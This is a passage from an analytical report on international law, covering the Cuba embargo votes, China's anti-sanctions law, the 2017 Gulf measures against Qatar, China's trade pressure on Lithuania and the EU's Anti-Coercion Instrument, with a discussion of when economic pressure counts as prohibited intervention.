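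States' reasons for opposing the embargo matter more than the vote totals, because some states object on grounds other than law. Eritrea, speaking for a group of states called the Friends in Defense of the UN Charter, described the embargo as a grave and systematic violation of international law. Uganda, for the Non-Aligned Movement, called the tightened measures collective punishment. Singapore, for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, focused on shortages of medicine and falling food production, according to Xinhua's *U.S. embargo on Cuba draws overwhelming UN condemnation for 34th straight year* (2026). Australia and New Zealand had voted yes the year before because the embargo "restricts open trade and investment", in the words of the Permanent Mission of Australia to the United Nations' *Explanation of Vote* (2025). That is an objection based on economic policy, and a government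 could hold it while believing the embargo is legal.

The states that moved away from Cuba did not offer a new theory of sanctions either. Many of those that voted no or abstained in 2025 cited Cuba's support for Russia's war in Ukraine, the Miami Herald reported, and the United States had lobbied a good deal. The US ambassador, Mike Waltz, argued in 2026 that the Cuban government had caused the country's troubles. "There is no blockade," he said, citing more than $876 million in American exports to the island in eight months.

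### The case that unilateral sanctions are illegal

Governments that consider unilateral sanctions illegal in general usually begin by citing the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, which the General Assembly adopted in 1974. Article 32 repeats the Friendly Relations Declaration's ban on economic coercion almost word for word, but leaves out the phrase about securing advantages.

They also cite the Assembly's resolutions on "unilateral coercive measures". The Assembly votes every year on one about human rights, which usually passes with well over 100 votes in favour and around 50 against. Most developing countries support it, along with China and Russia. The United States, the EU's members, Britain, Canada, Japan and Australia vote no. In June 2025 the Assembly created an annual day against such measures, by 116 votes to 51 with 6 abstentions.

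Since 2014 the UN Human Rights Council has had a special rapporteur, an independent expert, on the effects of unilateral coercive measures. Alena Douhan, a Belarusian lawyer who took up the post in 2020, has reported on how sanctions impede medical supplies, food imports and humanitarian work, including through "overcompliance", when banks refuse even permitted payments for fear of penalties. She argues that most unilateral sanctions are unlawful. But in a 2021 report she defined "unilateral coercive measures" more narrowly than its use as a political slogan suggests. Her definition excludes genuine retorsion and covers only acts that breach the sanctioning state's obligations and that the law of state responsibility does not excuse.

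### Why a large majority does not make custom

A General Assembly resolution is only evidence of what states accept as law, and a yes vote is good evidence only if the state cast it for a legal reason. In the Cuba debates, states often voted for other reasons. For years almost every EU member voted against the US embargo while imposing sanctions of its own and opposing the general resolutions on unilateral measures. Those votes are consistent with an objection to extraterritorial laws, but not with a belief that all unilateral sanctions are illegal.

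It also matters which states dissent. The Assembly adopted the 1974 Charter with only six votes against and ten abstentions, but those sixteen states included most of the large Western economies. In a 1977 arbitration between Texaco and Libya, the arbitrator refused to treat the Charter's article on nationalisation as custom, largely because those states had not accepted it. The same objection applies to Article 32 where it goes beyond the 1970 Declaration, which all states accepted. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The Assembly had repeatedly declared their use illegal, but with substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions, so the Court found that the resolutions fell short of establishing *opinio juris*.

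Finally, for a ban to become customary law, states have to behave broadly as if it existed, but many that condemn unilateral sanctions also use them. Even if a ban did develop, states that had consistently opposed it could claim an exemption.

The same caution applies when support for Cuba falls. Cuba received 57 fewer votes in 2026 than in 2024, but a government that abstained out of anger over Ukraine was not declaring secondary sanctions lawful.

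### What the resolutions actually condemn

Rebecca Barber, an international lawyer, argued in *An Exploration of the General Assembly's Troubled Relationship with Unilateral Sanctions* (2021) that the gap between the Assembly's resolutions and customary law is smaller than people suppose. On her reading, the resolutions do not condemn every sanction that lacks Security Council approval.

The resolutions' wording gives her a good deal of support. The yearly human rights resolution urges states to stop using unilateral measures "not in accordance with international law", which by definition excludes lawful retorsion and valid countermeasures. The Cuba resolution is also narrower than its title. According to Xinhua's summary, it calls on states not to apply laws "such as" Helms-Burton, whose extraterritorial effects harm other states' sovereignty and companies. The Assembly has also requested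 sanctions itself, asking members in 1962 to boycott South African goods and close their ports to South African ships because of apartheid.

Another resolution, which the Assembly usually takes up every two years, is harder to fit into this account. It opposes coercive economic measures against developing countries that UN organs have not authorised "or" that are inconsistent with the UN Charter. The "or" suggests that lack of authorisation is enough for a measure to be covered, but the sentence also requires that the measure conflict with the principles of the trading system.

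If the resolutions condemn only illegal sanctions, as Barber reads them, they settle very little, because one still has to look elsewhere to find out which sanctions are illegal. Many sponsors clearly intend a broader condemnation, and Western governments vote no because they expect others to use the texts to support one. Still, a lawyer who wants to prove a general ban has to rely on what states wrote, which is mostly narrower.

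### Why frequent practice does not make sanctions lawful

States do not need a customary rule permitting them to impose sanctions. A state may stop trading with another unless a rule forbids it. States have long imposed sanctions, usually claiming a right to do so, and this record is mainly useful as strong evidence against the claim that a general ban exists.

The record of sanctions proves less about any particular measure. Much of it consists of responses to serious wrongs, such as apartheid in South Africa or Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A government that joins in may believe only that states can pressure a lawbreaker, so its conduct is poor evidence for a right to pressure a country into changing a policy it is entitled to have.

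The practice of imposing one kind of sanction does not justify another. The EU freezes assets and bans trade, but it rejects the Helms-Burton Act and holds that some economic coercion is unlawful. Its practice therefore supports primary sanctions and counts against secondary sanctions of the American type. States that impose sanctions also remain bound by their treaties. In 1986, the International Court of Justice found that the US embargo on Nicaragua breached a commercial treaty between the two countries. The agreed rule against coercive intervention also still applies, however common sanctions become.

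### China's position

China says that unilateral sanctions are illegal when they lack both a basis in international law and the approval of the Security Council, where China holds a veto. In a 2016 declaration with Russia, it described them as an example of some states imposing their will on others. It also condemns "long-arm jurisdiction", its term for laws like Helms-Burton.

China nevertheless has an extensive sanctions law of its own. In January 2021 its commerce ministry issued rules that allow it to forbid compliance with foreign extraterritorial measures, much as the EU does. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law followed in June. It authorises visa bans, asset freezes and transaction bans against people and organisations that help to make or carry out "discriminatory" measures against China. These sanctions can extend to their relatives and to companies they run. Anyone who implements the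 foreign measures can also be sued in a Chinese court. Regulations issued in March 2025 added details, including limits on trade, investment and data transfers.

China reconciles its opposition to unilateral sanctions with its own use of them by treating foreign sanctions as wrongful and its own as countermeasures. Article 3 of its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law gives it a right to respond when a foreign state violates international law, uses domestic legislation to suppress China and interferes in China's internal affairs. This position is coherent and has some legal significance, because the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that a state that defends its conduct by appealing to an exception tends to confirm the rule. China can therefore defend its sanctions as countermeasures without conceding that states may impose sanctions first.

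Critics object that China's justification for its counter-sanctions assumes that the foreign sanctions were unlawful, which is the point in dispute. In March 2021 the EU banned four Chinese officials from travelling to Europe and froze their assets over abuses in Xinjiang, and China responded with sanctions on ten Europeans, including members of parliament and scholars. If the European measures were lawful, China had no prior wrong to answer. It could still refuse visas to Europeans as ordinary retorsion, but it would then be doing what it tells other states they may not do. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law also goes further than this justification allows. Article 15 extends it to foreign acts that endanger China's sovereignty, security or "development interests", and an act can harm a country's development interests without breaking international law. China's rare-earth controls of October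 2025 applied to companies in third countries, which is long-arm jurisdiction in any ordinary sense of the phrase.

Critics also point to pressure that China does not acknowledge. After Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of Covid-19 in 2020, China imposed heavy duties on Australian barley and wine and obstructed other imports. It cited dumping and technical faults, and never said it was punishing Australia. A call for an inquiry is not a wrongful act, so China could not have justified the restrictions as countermeasures. The restrictions are politically awkward for China, but they are weak evidence of customary international law, because China denied imposing sanctions and so claimed no right to impose them.

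## The 2017 measures against Qatar

On June 5, 2017, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut diplomatic relations with Qatar and closed their ports and airspace to it. Later that month they sent it thirteen written demands, including that it shut down the Al Jazeera television network and reduce its ties with Iran. These demands make the four governments' purpose hard to dispute, whereas China never admitted to punishing Australia in 2020. Lawyers disagree about whether the pressure amounted to coercion, and about which of the demands Qatar was free to refuse.

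### The flight bans, expulsions and trade cuts

The dispute predated the 2017 measures. The four governments accused Qatar of funding terrorism and supporting their political opponents. Three of them had withdrawn their ambassadors in 2014, and Qatar had signed a series of agreements in Riyadh in 2013 and 2014 meant to end the dispute. It escalated again on May 23, 2017, when the Qatar News Agency published remarks attributed to Qatar's emir, as Hofer and Ferro recount in *Sanctioning Qatar*. Qatar said that hackers had planted the remarks.

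The four states barred Qatari aircraft from their airports and airspace, according to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 14 July 2020* (2020). Other countries' aircraft needed approval from the four states' aviation authorities to fly to or from Qatar. Saudi Arabia also closed Qatar's only land border, through which much of its food arrived. Dipublico's *Port State Jurisdiction Beyond Oceans Governance* describes restrictions on people, ships and aircraft linked to Qatar, and lists several more countries that cut ties, including Yemen, Mauritania and the Maldives.

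The measures also affected individuals. The three Gulf states gave Qatari citizens 14 days to leave and called their own citizens home from Qatar within the same period. Bahrain invalidated the passports of its citizens who stayed in Qatar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will Qatar agree to Arab countries' new list of demands?* (2017). Many Gulf families include more than one nationality, so the orders split households.

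Kuwait, which was mediating, delivered the list of demands, and the press reported it on June 23. Qatar had ten days to accept. If it did, it would face monthly compliance audits for a year, quarterly audits for another year, and annual audits for a decade after that.

### Qatar's resistance and the settlement

Qatar's foreign minister told the Los Angeles Times that his government would not negotiate until the four states lifted the measures. A government spokesman said their real aim was "limiting Qatar's sovereignty, and outsourcing our foreign policy". The US Secretary of State had asked for "reasonable and actionable" demands, while President Trump publicly supported the measures.

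Qatar held out by importing food from Turkey and Iran, rerouting shipping through Oman, and spending tens of billions of dollars of its reserves to support its banks and economy. The pressure pushed it closer to Turkey and Iran, although the list of demands was meant to separate it from them.

The crisis ended on January 5, 2021, at a summit in Al-Ula, Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia reopened its border and airspace, and officials said that Qatar would suspend its legal cases. Al Jazeera stayed on the air and the Turkish base stayed open. Qatar still objected to such pressure on legal grounds. That September it told the UN Human Rights Council that victims of coercive measures should have a way to obtain compensation, according to the Qatari Foreign Ministry's *The State of Qatar Affirms Importance of Mechanisms to Compensate Victims*.

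### What the tribunals decided

No court had general authority over the dispute, so Qatar's lawyers looked for treaties that gave a tribunal jurisdiction over part of it. As a result, several tribunals ruled on parts of the dispute, but none decided whether the measures were prohibited intervention.

The main case began in October 2017, when Qatar complained about the flight bans to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which can settle disputes under the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation. The four states replied that the real dispute was much wider than aviation. They said the bans were lawful countermeasures against Qatar's breaches of the Riyadh agreements and other obligations, and that an aviation body was not competent to judge that claim. The Council rejected their objections by 23 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions, and the four states appealed to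 the International Court of Justice.

The Court upheld the Council's jurisdiction, reasoning that a disagreement can still be about the Chicago Convention even if it arises in a broader political context. The possibility that a government will plead countermeasures in its defence does not deprive the Council of jurisdiction. The Council could also consider matters outside aviation if necessary to decide an aviation dispute.

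On the same day, the Court gave a nearly identical judgment in an appeal by Bahrain, Egypt and the UAE under a separate agreement on air transit. According to the American Society of International Law, the judges unanimously rejected both appeals and upheld the Council's jurisdiction by fifteen votes to one in each.

These rulings make it harder for a state to avoid the jurisdiction of a treaty's tribunal by calling its measures countermeasures. They leave open whether the flight bans broke the Convention, whether Qatar had committed the earlier wrongs alleged against it, and whether the response was proportionate. In *International Court of Justice rules that Qatar can challenge airspace restrictions* (2020), the Embassy of Qatar in Havana expected the Council to resume its proceedings, but the Al-Ula settlement came before the Council had decided any of these questions.

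Qatar had less success in two other cases. In June 2020 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel accepted that the break in relations was an emergency that let Saudi Arabia invoke the security exception in the WTO's intellectual property agreement. The panel found that the exception covered measures that kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, but not Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate channel, because that failure had nothing to do with security. In February 2021 the International Court of Justice dismissed Qatar's case over the UAE's expulsion of Qataris, because the treaty against racial discrimination does not cover differences of treatment based on current nationality.

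### Demand, threat and harm

In *Revisiting Coercion as an Element of Prohibited Intervention in International Law*, Marko Milanovic (2023) uses Qatar to illustrate what he calls the extortion model of coercion. In this model, the coercing state makes a demand about something in the target's reserved domain, threatens harm if the target refuses, and may then inflict that harm. A demand alone is never coercive, since states ask each other for things all the time, and the wrong comes from linking the demand to the threat. His other model, the control model, covers acts that deprive a state of a choice without demanding anything.

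The harm need not be related to the demand. Closing airspace to Qatar Airways had nothing to do with Al Jazeera's reporting, but it gave Qatar's government a reason to reconsider keeping Al Jazeera open. Qatar still had a choice, but the pressure made refusing more harmful.

The measures began 18 days before the press reported the list of demands, but Milanovic, following his model, places the harm after Qatar's refusal. The difference has little effect on his model, because harm that will continue until the target gives in works much like a threat. It matters more for the defence of countermeasures, since an injured state must normally call on the wrongdoer to comply before it acts. The four governments could answer that they had been making similar complaints since 2013.

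The extortion model also makes intent easy to prove. A demand has to reach the target to have any effect, so the coercing state usually leaves evidence of what it wanted. The coercing state need not intend to carry out its threat. Milanovic counts a convincing bluff as coercion because a state that gives in to it has still acted under pressure.

He distinguishes four possible outcomes:

- The target refuses, and the coercing state does nothing.
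- The target gives in to the threat alone.
- The target refuses, suffers the harm and eventually gives in.
- The target suffers the harm and never gives in.

Qatar's case ended in the last of these four ways, and Cuba's has so far gone the same way. Milanovic argues that the pressure is coercive whichever way it ends, because the rule protects a state's freedom to decide, and an attempt to dictate the decision attacks that freedom even if it fails. If only successful pressure counted, a state would lose its legal claim by resisting. Qatar would have no complaint because it was rich, while a poorer country could complain about the same treatment. Caroline Krass, then general counsel of the US Department of Defense, made a similar argument in 2023, adding that requiring success would also deprive a state with strong defences of the right to respond with countermeasures.

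The law of state responsibility defines coercion more strictly. A state that coerces another into committing a wrongful act is responsible for that act, but the International Law Commission requires pressure that leaves "no effective choice but to comply". Qatar plainly had an effective choice. But that rule also helps decide whether the coerced state can escape blame for its own wrongdoing, which is a good reason to make it demanding. A state that objects to intervention is not asking to be excused for anything, so Milanovic's broader view seems right for intervention. That view does mean that a failed attempt cannot be dismissed as harmless and that some other test has to screen out trivial threats.

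### Which demands Qatar was free to refuse

Milanovic places most of the thirteen demands within Qatar's reserved domain. Qatar was free to choose its relations with Iran, host a Turkish base, fund Al Jazeera and other news outlets, and decide whether to align its military, political and economic policies with those of its neighbours.

A few demands may fall outside the reserved domain. The four governments told Qatar to stop funding terrorist groups, to stop interfering in their internal affairs, and to pay compensation for deaths and losses they said its policies had caused. International law forbids states to fund terrorist groups or interfere in each other's internal affairs, and a state that has committed a wrong owes reparation. If the accusations were true, the four governments were asking Qatar only to obey the law on these points. Qatar denied the accusations, and its foreign minister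 said the four governments had offered no proof.

Other demands mixed things Qatar was already obliged to do with things it was not. The four governments demanded that Qatar break with every organisation on their terrorism lists, including the Muslim Brotherhood, and accept all future updates to those lists. An existing duty not to support terrorism cannot extend to whatever groups another state may name later. They also demanded that Qatar trade with Iran only as US and international sanctions allowed, although US sanctions, unlike UN ones, do not bind Qatar.

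According to texts of the Riyadh agreements that leaked in July 2017, the parties had promised not to support hostile media, and a 2014 supplement mentioned Al Jazeera's coverage of Egypt. If those promises were binding, Qatar was no longer entirely free to decide what the network could broadcast about its neighbours. Judge Schwebel made a similar argument about Nicaragua's promises in 1986, and the majority answered that those were only political. The Riyadh agreements look more like legal commitments, but a promise to restrain hostile coverage would not require Qatar to close the network. Milanovic holds that a matter stays in the reserved domain as long as the state has some discretion over how to meet its obligation, and Qatar had several ways to meet this one.

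### Pressure to obey an existing obligation

This division of the demands matters because of a broader argument that forcing a state to meet its existing legal obligations is not intervention, however much pressure that takes, since those obligations lie outside its reserved domain.

Milanovic's example is the sanctions on Russia over its war in Ukraine. He thinks some are probably severe enough to be coercive, and they are certainly meant to change Russia's conduct. But Russia has no right to use force against Ukraine, so the sanctions do not interfere with a decision it is legally free to make. Any sanction that breaks another rule, such as one in WTO law, would still have to qualify as a countermeasure.

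This argument is attractive because it lets lawyers use the word "coercion" honestly. The non-intervention rule allows no exceptions for good causes, so governments that approve of a sanction tend to deny that it is coercive. Milanovic would rather admit the coercion and examine its purpose.

The obvious objection is that this lets any powerful state appoint itself an enforcer, accuse a weaker state of breaking the law, and then coerce it. The accusation may be mistaken or made in bad faith, often with no court able to check it, and the measures may be far out of proportion to the wrong. Milanovic replies that some self-help is unavoidable in a system without a central police force. The test is objective, so an enforcer that gets the law or the facts wrong has committed intervention, just as a state that takes countermeasures bears the risk of being mistaken. Proportionality becomes a requirement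 if the measures break some other rule.

This answer is reasonable in theory, but the Qatar case shows how small the risk can be in practice. The measures lasted three and a half years, and no tribunal decided whether Qatar had supported terrorism. The four governments never had to prove their accusation and faced no legal consequences for failing to do so.

The four states could not have relied on this argument for all their demands in any case, because Milanovic exempts pressure only if it is strictly confined to enforcing legal obligations. The demands about Iran, Turkey and the closure of Al Jazeera went well beyond that. A more careful government might publish only the demands with a legal basis and convey the others in private, which would make it hard for an outsider to show the pressure's real purpose.

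Jamnejad and Wood (2009), in *The Principle of Non-intervention*, discuss Security Council authorisation, consent and countermeasures as circumstances that may excuse an intervention. Milanovic thinks these general excuses are of little use here, because a state that truly consents has not been coerced, and if the demand is only that the target obey the law, there is no intervention to excuse. He accepts countermeasures in one situation, where a victim of intervention intervenes in return to make the other side stop. Jamnejad and Wood also recognise this situation.

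The choice between these approaches determines whether a state that merely refuses to trade in order to enforce the law, without breaking a treaty, must meet all the conditions for countermeasures. On Milanovic's view, it need not. The difference is smaller for Qatar because the flight bans and expulsions probably broke other rules. If so, the four governments would have needed the excuse of countermeasures on either approach.

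Scholars disagree about whether the 2017 measures against Qatar were lawful countermeasures. Almutawa argues that they may be, as a response to Qatar's failure to meet its obligations. The Istituto Affari Internazionali, a research institute in Rome, calls that defence untenable. The institute has the better case on the measures as a whole. States may use countermeasures only to end a wrong and obtain reparation for it, and may not override basic human rights in doing so. The demand that Qatar close a Turkish base goes beyond the first limit, and expelling people from their homes at two weeks' notice is hard to reconcile with the second.

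### Force and other agreed examples only

If most of the demands concerned Qatar's reserved domain, the remaining question is how harmful a measure must be to count as coercion. Milanovic sets out three possible thresholds. The narrowest, which he associates with the lawyer Ori Pomson, covers the use or threat of force, support for armed rebels, and any other acts that states have specifically agreed to call coercive. It excludes economic sanctions because states have never agreed to call them coercive.

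State practice gives this threshold considerable support. The International Court of Justice did not regard the US embargo on Nicaragua as intervention. The General Assembly's yearly resolutions on Cuba reaffirm the principle of non-intervention but, as Milanovic points out, do not describe the embargo as a breach of it. A government can also apply the threshold without measuring anyone's suffering.

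On this view, the measures against Qatar were not coercive. Saudi Arabia threatened to dig a canal that would turn Qatar into an island, but the canal would have been on its own side of the border. The only doubt is whether the four governments threatened to attack. Kuwait's emir said in September 2017 that mediation had stopped military action, but the four governments denied ever considering it. A threat of force to obtain the thirteen demands would meet even the narrowest threshold for coercion.

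Critics say this threshold is too narrow because another rule already bans force, so a ban on intervention that covered little else would be largely redundant. It would also adapt slowly, since every new method of pressure would be permitted until states agreed to prohibit it. A defender can reply that states are entitled to a limited rule if that is all they accepted. But states also accepted the Friendly Relations Declaration, which names economic measures.

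### Harm that violates the target's rights

A second threshold would treat any wrongful act against the target or its nationals as coercive if a state used or threatened it to extract a concession. Breaches of trade law, investment treaties or human rights would qualify. Antonios Tzanakopoulos holds that lawful acts can never amount to economic coercion. Mohamed Helal largely agrees, but would count lawful measures as coercive when they form part of a package with unlawful ones.

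The case against the four governments is strong under this threshold. The Istituto Affari Internazionali argues that the airspace closure broke Article 5 of the Chicago Convention, which lets foreign charter flights cross a member's territory. A state may suspend that right in an emergency, but only if the suspension applies to aircraft of every nationality, and the four states singled out Qatar. The institute also suggests that freezing the assets of 59 people and a dozen organisations may have been indirect expropriation. On Helal's version, such breaches could make the whole package coercive, including measures that would have been lawful alone, such as cutting diplomatic relations.

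The result still depends on whether the flight bans were valid countermeasures and whether a security exception covered the trade cuts, and nobody settled either question. Acts justified on either ground would not be wrongful and could not count as coercion under this threshold.

Critics usually object that the rule again becomes redundant, since it would forbid only what some other rule already forbids. Milanovic replies that calling an act intervention marks it as a more serious wrong than, say, a breach of a trade agreement. He adds that the threshold also covers threats. Threatening to break a trade agreement may not itself be illegal, but it would become intervention if a state used the threat to dictate another state's foreign policy.

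The 1986 judgment is harder to reconcile with this view, because the US embargo broke a treaty with Nicaragua and the Court still did not count it as intervention. A supporter could reply that the Court dismissed the intervention claim before it examined the treaty and never returned to the point. That may be true, but it implies that the Court overlooked whether the treaty breach made the embargo an intervention.

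### Harm severe enough even if lawful

Milanovic would go further and count severe harm as coercion even when the act causing it breaks no other rule. Derek Bowett argued in 1972 that an improper purpose could make lawful economic measures coercive. Under a severity threshold, ending aid to a country that depends on it could be intervention if the donor meant to dictate how that country is governed. Of the three thresholds, only this one could turn what would otherwise be pure retorsion into a violation.

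Milanovic defends the idea by comparing it to blackmail. Revealing an affair and asking for money, for example, are each lawful, but many legal systems make it a crime to demand money by threatening to reveal the affair. Similarly, a state may be free to stop trading with its neighbour and to ask it to close a television station, yet not be free to make trade depend on the closure.

The comparison shows that such a rule is possible, since many countries have one, but not which threats it should prohibit. A union leader who threatens a strike to win higher wages is bargaining, but one who threatens it to obtain a private payment may be committing extortion. The threat is the same in both cases, so its lawfulness depends on whether the demand is a proper one to make by that means. National laws therefore include a test of justification. German law requires the threat to be "reprehensible" in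 relation to its aim, and English law requires the demand to be "unwarranted". The non-intervention rule has no such test, and states would find it hard to agree on one.

English judges have also declined to extend the idea to states. Ukraine argued that Russia had used illegitimate pressure to make it take on a debt governed by English law. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court held that economic measures between states could not be duress under English contract law, partly because they had been "part of the armoury of the state since classical times". It left Russia's alleged threats of force for trial. The ruling does not bind anyone on intervention, but it shows that a court can recognise something like blackmail between companies without recognising it between governments.

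The main objection to a severity threshold is that it is vague, since nobody can say in advance how much pressure is too much. For years Greece blocked Macedonia's entry into NATO to make it change its name, a choice that is clearly a country's own. Milanovic leaves open whether that pressure was severe enough. He answers the vagueness objection by arguing that the threshold can be set high and that international law already uses similar standards, such as the "scale and effects" that distinguish an armed attack from a lesser use of force. Australia and Germany have referred to scale or severity in their official statements on coercion.

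To assess severity, Milanovic, citing Jamnejad and Wood, would consider the capabilities of both states and how far one depends on the other. The same threat could therefore be severe for a tiny state like San Marino but not for the United States. Helal objects that it would be difficult to prove that the harm caused a change of policy. Milanovic answers that nobody should have to prove this, because severity depends on the size of the harm, not on whether it changed policy.

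Millar and Tilahun (2026) suggest the laws of war as another source of standards. These laws require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive harm to civilians. Millar and Tilahun say that similar principles for economic coercion remain badly underdeveloped, and they are especially concerned with sanctions that cut countries off from reserve currencies and payment networks. Such principles would help to identify the cruellest sanctions, but they would measure harm to civilians rather than pressure on their government, and either can be severe without the other.

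The measures against Qatar can reasonably be called severe. Three neighbours and Egypt acted together, closed the only land border, restricted air and sea routes, and separated families. When the measures began, Qatar could not know how well it would cope. But it remained one of the richest countries in the world and soon found other suppliers. On Milanovic's approach, Qatar's wealth is relevant to how much harm the measures were likely to do, but its refusal to give in is not. The two are hard to separate in practice, because Qatar's refusal to give in is also the best evidence that it could bear the harm.

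A tribunal would also have to explain why these measures were coercive when the US embargo on a much poorer Nicaragua was not. It could point to the flight bans and expulsions, which went beyond a refusal to trade, and to a written ultimatum that included twelve years of audits. These differences concern the kind of measure and the nature of the demand as much as the amount of harm.

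## The European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument

In late 2021 China blocked most imports from Lithuania, which had let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under its own name. Two years later the European Union adopted a law against this kind of pressure, Regulation 2023/2675, usually called the Anti-Coercion Instrument. It defines economic coercion, which neither the Friendly Relations Declaration nor the Nicaragua judgment did. In the preamble, the EU also declares that customary law prohibits some economic coercion, which is significant because the EU and its members impose many sanctions of their own.

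### China's restrictions on Lithuania

Taiwan's offices abroad are usually named after its capital, Taipei, because China regards Taiwan as one of its provinces. Lithuania accepted the name "Taiwanese Representative Office" instead. China expelled the Lithuanian ambassador and downgraded diplomatic relations. This was retorsion, because no state has to exchange ambassadors with another.

The trade restrictions are harder to classify. The European Commission's *WT/DS610*, a summary of the EU's later complaint, dates them to December 2021. Chinese customs rejected Lithuanian goods, multinational companies using Lithuanian inputs faced import restrictions, and China cut its exports to Lithuania. In February 2022 China formally banned Lithuanian alcohol, beef, dairy products, logs and peat on health grounds. Lithuanian exports to China in the first ten months of 2022 were 80 percent lower than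 a year earlier. China repeatedly denied orchestrating an official ban, according to TRT World's *EU drops WTO case against China*.

Unlike Qatar's neighbours, China published no list of demands. But the United States, a third party in the EU's case, thought the demand was clear enough from the facts. USTR's *U.S. Third Party Executive Summary* argued that China had decided to apply severe restrictions for as long as Lithuania allowed the office's name. On that reading, the restrictions fit Milanovic's extortion model, with an unwritten demand and harm that would continue until Lithuania gave in.

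CGTN (2022), a Chinese state broadcaster, presented the restrictions as a proper reaction to a broken promise. China saw the office as violating the one-China principle in the communiqué that established its relations with Lithuania. If the communiqué was binding and covered the name of an unofficial office, Lithuania was not free to choose that name. Even then, trade restrictions that broke World Trade Organization (WTO) rules would have had to qualify as countermeasures, and a government that denies imposing a ban can hardly have given the notice that countermeasures require.

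### The complaint at the WTO

The EU complained to the WTO on January 27, 2022, arguing, among other things, that China had broken the GATT's rules on equal treatment and import bans. A panel was in place by April 2023, according to Kanth (2025), in *WTO*, but it suspended its work at the EU's request in January 2024. It resumed a year later and stopped again within three days, also at the EU's request. In a notice circulated on December 1, 2025, the EU ended the case because its "key objectives" had been met and "relevant trade has resumed".

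Trade had recovered only partly when the EU first suspended the case. South China Morning Post's *EU suspends WTO dispute with China over alleged economic coercion of Lithuania* reports that China's imports from Lithuania were $14.2 million in December 2023, down from $43.1 million three years earlier. Lithuania did not oppose the final withdrawal, but its foreign ministry said that China still restricted five categories of exports and had sanctions on two Lithuanian banks, according to Via Baltica's *Lithuania*.

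A WTO ruling would not have settled whether China had intervened in Lithuania's affairs. WTO panels decide only whether a measure is compatible with WTO rules, and cannot find a breach of the non-intervention rule (Fernández Pons 2024). As with Qatar, the available tribunal could judge the measures used to exert pressure, but not whether they amounted to coercion.

Lithuania has since moved closer to what China wanted. On September 24, 2026, its foreign ministry asked Taiwan to rename its Vilnius office by October 1 and offered an investment agreement and tax talks in return, according to Daily Baltic's *Lithuanian ministry urges Taiwan to rename Vilnius office* (2026). The office refused, but on December 1 the president's chief foreign policy adviser called the change "a very small matter". Daily Baltic's *Lithuania says Taiwan office can stay under a new name* (2026) notes that Lithuania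 is also negotiating with China to restore diplomatic ties. The ministry said it wanted the change because the name hindered business with Taiwan, so a new name would not prove that the trade restrictions had worked, though it would look that way to other small countries.

### How the Regulation defines economic coercion

European officials began discussing an anti-coercion law when the first Trump administration imposed steel and aluminium tariffs and threatened companies building the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline. The German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Anti Coercion Instrument* calls China's treatment of Lithuania the immediate catalyst. The law took effect on December 27, 2023.

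Under Article 2(1) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675*, economic coercion exists when a non-EU country applies or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment "in order to prevent or obtain" a particular act by the EU or a member state. The measure or threat must thereby interfere in their "legitimate sovereign choices". The targeted act can be as minor as a statement of position, and the pressure need not succeed.

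This is close to Milanovic's extortion model. Article 2(2) lists five things the EU must consider before it decides that a measure fits the definition:

- how intense, severe, frequent, broad and long-lasting the measure is, and how much pressure it creates
- whether the country has a pattern of such interference, including against others
- how far the measure encroaches on an area of European sovereignty
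- whether the country is acting on a legitimate concern that is internationally recognised
- whether it first made serious attempts, in good faith, to settle the matter by negotiation or adjudication

The EU gave these factors no weights or minimum figures. Under Recital 15 of the preamble, the factors should limit the law to coercion with a "sufficiently serious impact" and to credible threats. Recitals help lawyers interpret the law but create no obligations.

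### From examination to response

The procedure has five main steps:

1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, examines the foreign measure, normally for no more than four months.
2. If the Commission finds coercion, it asks the Council, where member governments vote, to confirm the finding. The Council decides by qualified majority, which takes at least 15 of the 27 governments, and should normally act within ten weeks.
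3. The Commission tells the foreign country to stop and offers consultations, which may lead to negotiation, mediation or international adjudication.
4. If the coercion continues, the Commission may adopt response measures that are necessary and in the EU's interest. It normally has up to six months to assess whether these conditions are met. A committee of member states votes on the measures, and the Commission cannot adopt them if the committee delivers no opinion.
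5. The measures normally take effect within three months, and the foreign country can still avoid them by stopping.

The EU would take well over a year to respond if every step took its full normal time. These time limits are maximums, however, and the Commission may skip some of the warnings in urgent cases.

The possible responses include tariffs, limits on imports and exports, exclusion from public contracts, and restrictions on services, foreign investment, banking and intellectual property. They must be proportionate and may not exceed the injury to the EU.

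### What the Regulation says about customary law

The instrument's definition of economic coercion does not require the foreign measure to be illegal. If a government withdrew a favour it was free to withdraw, the EU could still find economic coercion if the aim was to change a European policy. The EU can therefore call an act coercive under its own law without claiming that the act breaks international law.

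According to recital 5 of the preamble, the Friendly Relations Declaration's ban on economic coercion "reflects customary international law". Under recital 15, coercion is internationally wrongful when a country uses measures such as trade restrictions to get the target to do something that it has no duty to do and that falls within its sovereignty. The coercion must also reach "a certain qualitative or quantitative threshold", which is undefined but depends on the objectives and the means.

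Under Article 8(4), the EU may break its obligations toward a foreign country only "insofar as" that country's measure is an internationally wrongful act. The EU may therefore take countermeasures, such as raising a tariff above the level it has promised at the WTO, only if the coercion is wrongful. If the coercion breaks no international rule, the EU may respond only with retorsion, such as raising a tariff that no agreement limits.

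The Commission's 2021 draft already contained most of recital 15. The draft, as Andersen quotes it, said that coercion in these circumstances "is prohibited under international law", while the final text calls it "prohibited and therefore a wrongful act". The added words use the vocabulary of state responsibility and make the link to countermeasures explicit. IELP Blog's *The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument* (2022) had criticised the draft for leaving unclear whether the EU meant to respond only to unlawful coercion or also to lawful political pressure. The final text covers both, and Article 8(4) separates the permitted responses.

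The drafters also reordered the definition. *The United States Seeks to Counter China’s “Economic Coercion”* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, quotes an earlier version that began with a country that "interferes in the legitimate sovereign choices" of the EU through trade measures. The adopted version starts with the measure and its purpose, then adds "thereby interfering". This makes it slightly easier to treat interference as a result of the measure and its purpose, although the EU still has to decide whether the choice at stake was legitimate.

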